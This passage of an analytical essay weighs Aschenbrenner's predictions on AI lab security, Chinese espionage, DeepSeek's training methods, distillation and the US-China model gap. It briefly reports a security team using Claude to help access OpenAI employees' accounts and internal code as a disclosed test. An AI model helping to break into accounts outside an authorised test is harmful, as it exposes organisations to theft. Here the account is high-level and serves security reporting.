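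Hackers linked to China have targeted people who work on AI. The security company Proofpoint found that some had posed as former US officials and an Anthropic employee to get into the accounts of American policy researchers (DiMolfetta 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). But policy researchers do not usually hold training recipes. American law enforcement and intelligence officials publicly accused Chinese AI companies of copying in September 2026, but the copying they described was distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs (Rozen and Vicens 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*).

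A test by three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron suggests that a thief could have taken much more. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob describe how they got into several OpenAI employees' accounts on July 25, 2026, which gave them access to the company's internal code. They submitted one harmless change to prove it, stole nothing, and took care not to learn anything sensitive. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the operation took less than 72 hours. According to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), people told *The Wall Street Journal* that this code contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of hearing about the problem. The test showed that a small company with help from Anthropic's Claude models could get within reach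 of the secrets Aschenbrenner wanted to protect, and China's intelligence services have far more people and money.

### Did the breakthroughs leak on schedule?

Aschenbrenner predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026. That date has passed, and these cases don't show whether he was right. A leak could have gone unreported. OpenAI kept the 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, and a successful spy has every reason to keep quiet. The prediction is also hard to test because "leak" could include a conversation at a party or a researcher's change of employer, and nobody can be sure which breakthroughs are key before AGI exists.

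The quality of Chinese models gives some indirect evidence of how much theft helps. They were still about six months behind American models in April 2026, so theft had not yet brought China level. Aschenbrenner quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already "getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". If Andreessen was right, China had had complete access for two years, and secrets were not enough to close the gap. If he was wrong, either the labs were harder to steal from than Aschenbrenner thought or China was not trying very hard. Chinese spies may also have had the secrets but failed to get them to the engineers who could use them.

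### What better security would cost

Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks and as much physical protection as the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified information, undergo strict vetting and constant monitoring, and have less freedom to leave their jobs. No one could run code without approval from several people, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would regularly test the defences by trying to break in.

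The labs were far from this in 2024. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale. Level 3 was meant to stop a country like North Korea, and level 4 was the minimum for any chance against the most capable states.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets. They think most leading developers might already have the measures in the lowest two, which amount to ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds programmes to catch insiders and stricter separation of networks. Levels 4 and 5 look much like Aschenbrenner's plan, with isolated and shielded facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need the government's help to reach them. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state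 espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun hiring from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies. But the Hacktron test gives little reason to think OpenAI was near the upper levels that summer. The law does not require OpenAI to reach them, and Lohn says California's and New York's AI laws make only general demands about cybersecurity.

RAND's work supports Aschenbrenner's view that algorithmic secrets leak easily. The experts it consulted thought human sources and careless staff were highly feasible routes for every kind of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states. It gives less support to his view that the labs should protect secrets to a very high standard years before they do the same for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at only level 2. Weights sit on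 a limited number of servers, while secrets are spread across documents, conversations and people, so protecting secrets interferes much more with daily work.

Even a government project might not keep China out. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that if stealing AGI weights were China's top priority, it could probably take them from a private company that had done everything possible to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10%. In December 2026, American officials said that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Aschenbrenner had admitted that the government's record was imperfect, but he thought no one else had the necessary expertise and legal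 powers.

He also accepted that security would slow research down, but argued that keeping 90% of America's speed as a national advantage was better than having no advantage because China had stolen everything. That is right if the slowdown is about 10%, which over two years would lose the United States about two and a half months of progress. This would be worthwhile if secrecy preserved a six-month lead, but a 25% slowdown would use up the whole six months.

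The strictest security could well slow research that much. AI Futures expects many researchers to quit if the government moves them to a military base and takes away their phones. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Heim for ChinaTalk, argued that the leading labs succeed because their staff share results freely and come from all over the world. Heim agreed that fully classified research would be slower. He preferred to protect each company better from outsiders while letting its staff talk freely among themselves, and said that some useful measures would not reduce efficiency.

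Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers could do more damage than the security rules. In early 2025 *spy mania!*, a jasmi.news newsletter by a journalist who had investigated the subject for *Business Insider*, reported that talented Chinese people were already turning down AI jobs in America or having to go back to China. These reports come from interviews, so they don't show how many people left. The journalist thought there probably were Chinese spies in Silicon Valley, but pointed out that some AI labs have whole teams in which nobody has an American passport. Lohn also told the commission that American policies that drove away foreign researchers had helped China recruit.

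Aschenbrenner wanted to vet and monitor the few dozen people at each lab who needed to know the details of a breakthrough. He did not propose excluding people by nationality, but if vetting means an American security clearance, it would shut out many of the foreign researchers the labs depend on. Some of them would take what they knew to Chinese companies, so China would not have to steal it.

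## What DeepSeek showed about Chinese innovation and copying

Aschenbrenner thought China needed to steal because he had a low opinion of its recent research. In Situational Awareness he granted that China published more AI papers than the United States, but he did not think its researchers had "driven any of the key breakthroughs in recent years." He wrote that Chinese work had once mattered more, citing an early paper by the search company Baidu on how models improve with scale. He dismissed many newer Chinese models as "mere ripoffs of American open source releases." His example was Yi-34B, which had almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2.

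In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he also predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would "have a much harder time competing" now that the leading labs kept their methods secret. He thought China would be stuck at the data wall without those labs' breakthroughs.

Two models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, tested both views within eight months. The company released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and it published the weights of both along with papers on how it had made them.

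### How V3 got more out of its chips

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a mixture of experts, meaning many of its layers contain a large number of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only those with the highest scores, plus any shared experts that process every token. This lets the model store a great deal of knowledge without the computation needed to run all its weights for every token.

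A router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described a different solution. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable number that is added to its score when the router chooses which experts to use. After each training step, it lowered the number for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few. The number affects which experts run but not how much their output counts.

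DeepSeek also saved memory. To write each new word, a language model uses stored information about all the earlier ones, so the store grows with the text. V3 compresses the information for each token into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the rest when needed. DeepSeek introduced this method, which it calls multi-head latent attention, in its V2 model in May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner published his essay.

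The company trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while they exchanged data, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process and take up less memory. The full run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek priced these at a rental rate of $2 each:

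2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

As DeepSeek pointed out, this figure covers only the official training run, not the earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. At the $20,000 to $25,000 that Aschenbrenner quoted for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost $41 million to $51 million.

Even the cost of the final run is less surprising given how quickly training costs normally fall. DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was about seven months older. At Aschenbrenner's baseline rate of half an order of magnitude a year, the compute needed to match a given model roughly halves in that time. If GPT-4o had cost $30 million to train (an illustrative figure), a model as good as V3 would be expected to cost about $15 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million would then be 2.7 times cheaper than expected, or about ten months ahead of the trend.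 That is impressive for a company with restricted chips, but it does not make large clusters unnecessary.

### How R1 learned to reason

R1 bears more directly on Aschenbrenner's argument, because he had thought that a way for models to learn by practising might be the key to AGI and one of America's "most prized secrets". *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explained how DeepSeek got a model to learn this way.

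They began with the basic version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a single result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A simple program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format, and the training method compared each answer's reward with the average for its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

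Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. A lone correct answer among 16 would have an advantage of 3.87, so rare successes on hard problems influence training most. An older method, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well each answer is going. DeepSeek's method doesn't need one, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

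DeepSeek trained this first version, R1-Zero, without showing it examples of how to reason. Its score on a 2024 American high school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added written examples and further training to produce R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. On simple factual questions, R1 was well behind, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%.

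The additional training took 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. These figures don't include training V3, on which R1 depends, or the experiments Guo and colleagues ran first on a smaller model.

### Invention, engineering and rediscovery

DeepSeek did far more than change a few lines of Llama 2. It invented latent attention and the method for balancing experts. It also improved the mixture of experts, an older idea that Google's researchers had published and developed, by dividing the model into smaller experts. Training such a large model with 8-bit numbers was mainly excellent engineering. But none of this was a breakthrough on the scale of the original language models, so Aschenbrenner could still say that Americans had made the biggest discoveries.

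DeepSeek seems to have rediscovered an American secret, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it did not publish the details. DeepSeek published a working recipe four months later. OpenAI's announcement must have helped, since a lab with few chips can commit them more confidently once it knows that an approach works. This is a problem for any policy of secrecy that still lets companies sell the results. Anyone with a subscription could see o1 reason its way through a problem, while the German physicists in Aschenbrenner's story never saw an American reactor that used graphite.

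A Chinese lab can catch up through its own inventions, published research, distillation or theft. DeepSeek's papers show the first two, though a paper cannot prove where its ideas came from. V3's training data also provides some indirect evidence of help from American models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them. They said that DeepSeek had not deliberately included such material in the final stage of V3's pretraining.

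### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, usually works in four steps:

1. The developer writes many prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as programming or using software tools.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, normally through the paid service that business customers use.
3. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

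The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work, and the grades serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. DeepSeek did so openly with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

The copying company sees only the other model's answers, not its weights or training recipe, and its own model improves mainly at the kinds of tasks it asked about. It must already have a capable model and the chips to train it further. As Toner told the Senate in April 2026, distillation can let a developer speed up or skip parts of training but does not let it steal a whole model. Because distillation requires someone else to have built a better model first, it is not a way to take the lead.

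In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

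MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, although some commentators have attributed all 16 million to it. Even so few exchanges could be valuable, because some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a reasoning model. But Anthropic did not connect this activity with V3 or R1.

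OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. Anthropic, which is not a neutral party, says that these Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Toner found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought this was probably not the main reason they kept up. She called Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative" and warned Congress against assuming that they succeed only by theft.

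Whether distillation is legally theft is unsettled. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the labs of violating corporate law, but Anthropic itself wrote of breaches of its terms of service, which are a contract matter, and of its regional restrictions. Toner said that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could amount to acquiring trade secrets by improper means. But much academic research uses the same technique legitimately, and a company that sells access to a model chooses to show customers its answers.

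Aschenbrenner's security plan would do little to stop rivals from copying a model through its answers. Guards, vetting and isolated data centres protect weights and training methods, but a company that sells access to its model has to send the answers to customers.

### What this does to the argument

DeepSeek supports Aschenbrenner's warning against counting China out and his view that Chinese engineers already had the tacit knowledge to use a stolen recipe. He had described large training runs as delicate, and DeepSeek reported that no failure during V3's training was serious enough to make it return to an earlier saved version.

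The same skill weakens his claim that China needed theft to get the key algorithms. DeepSeek invented its own form of attention and published a recipe for reasoning within months of OpenAI's announcement, so it can probably find other methods too. China might still save time by stealing them, but he had predicted that it would be stuck if they were kept secret.

DeepSeek's experience is consistent with compute being important. It trained V3 and R1 on American-designed chips, and released its next major model, V4, in April 2026 during a chip shortage. Chris McGuire, one of three experts who assessed V4 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), noted that DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer the larger version to most customers. American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Huawei says its own processors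 played a role, and Quartz (2026) reported that the proportion of Nvidia to Huawei chips was unknown.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

A lag measured in months usually means the time since an American company released a model with similar abilities. Its length depends heavily on which abilities the tests cover.

DeepSeek wrote in its own paper that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judged that the gap felt larger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put it at about eight months, in an evaluation by CAISI (2026) that used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI's statistical method treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong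 answers:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics competitions, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to general ability.

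Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with US models in July 2026, at least on some measures. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. That ranking came from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". But The Decoder (2026) reported that K3 was far behind the leading models in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills.

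| Who made the estimate | Chinese model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Its own comparison with leading models |
| Council on Foreign Relations | V4, April 2026 | about 7 months | Its fellows' reading of expert estimates |
| CAISI | V4, April 2026 | about 8 months | Nine benchmarks, some of them private |
| Fedasiuk | Kimi K3, July 2026 | a matter of weeks | His judgement after K3's release |

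CAISI counted only publicly released models. The stronger models that American labs have not released are the ones that would matter in an intelligence explosion, so the lead in the race that worried Aschenbrenner is probably longer than these figures suggest. None of the estimates covers a Chinese model newer than Kimi K3.

An eight-month lag is still surprisingly short. Aschenbrenner reckons that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so America's seven- to tenfold advantage in physical compute should by itself put it 10 to 12 months ahead. He also expected American labs, if they kept their secrets, to have better algorithms, equivalent to another 10 to 100 times the compute. Together, these advantages should put China about two to three years behind. The comparison is rough, because no single lab uses a country's total compute for one model, and Chinese labs also rent chips abroad. But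 it suggests that the leading Chinese labs have algorithms about as good as the American ones, whether they invented them, read about them, or made up the difference by distillation or theft.

### Is a lead of months worth protecting?

In June 2026, the forum post *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* graded eight of the essay's predictions. It marked only one wrong, the prediction that open source would fade and secret algorithms would give America a durable advantage. It judged three others on track, two open and two too early to grade. Its author disclosed that AI had probably written more than 30% of the text. The post put DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the leaders, at a fraction of the price. It also cited Epoch AI's view that DeepSeek's attention method and small experts were real innovations.

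The author argued that locking down the labs "buys time, not denial" if anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later. Widespread distillation would strengthen the verdict, since an advantage that rivals can copy cheaply does not last. A reader replied that open models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent, and that investors were clearly betting on closed ones. The author conceded that open models could survive while the leaders kept a real advantage, and promised to reopen the grade if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

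The grade is fair for the forecast about open models. It is less convincing as a refutation of Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy, because he wanted to buy time, even if only six months. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, as he does, should value an eight-month lead highly, while anyone who expects slower progress can reasonably see it as a commercial advantage that soon expires. The gap between released models, which the scorecard measures, can't settle that disagreement.

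Aschenbrenner predicted a large American lead only if American labs adopted strict secrecy. They never did, so the last two years have not tested what it would achieve. But even under a lockdown, Chinese labs would still have their own researchers, everything already published, and the answers of any American model on sale. To stop rivals from distilling its best model, a company would have to stop selling access to it and lose revenue that helps pay for its clusters.
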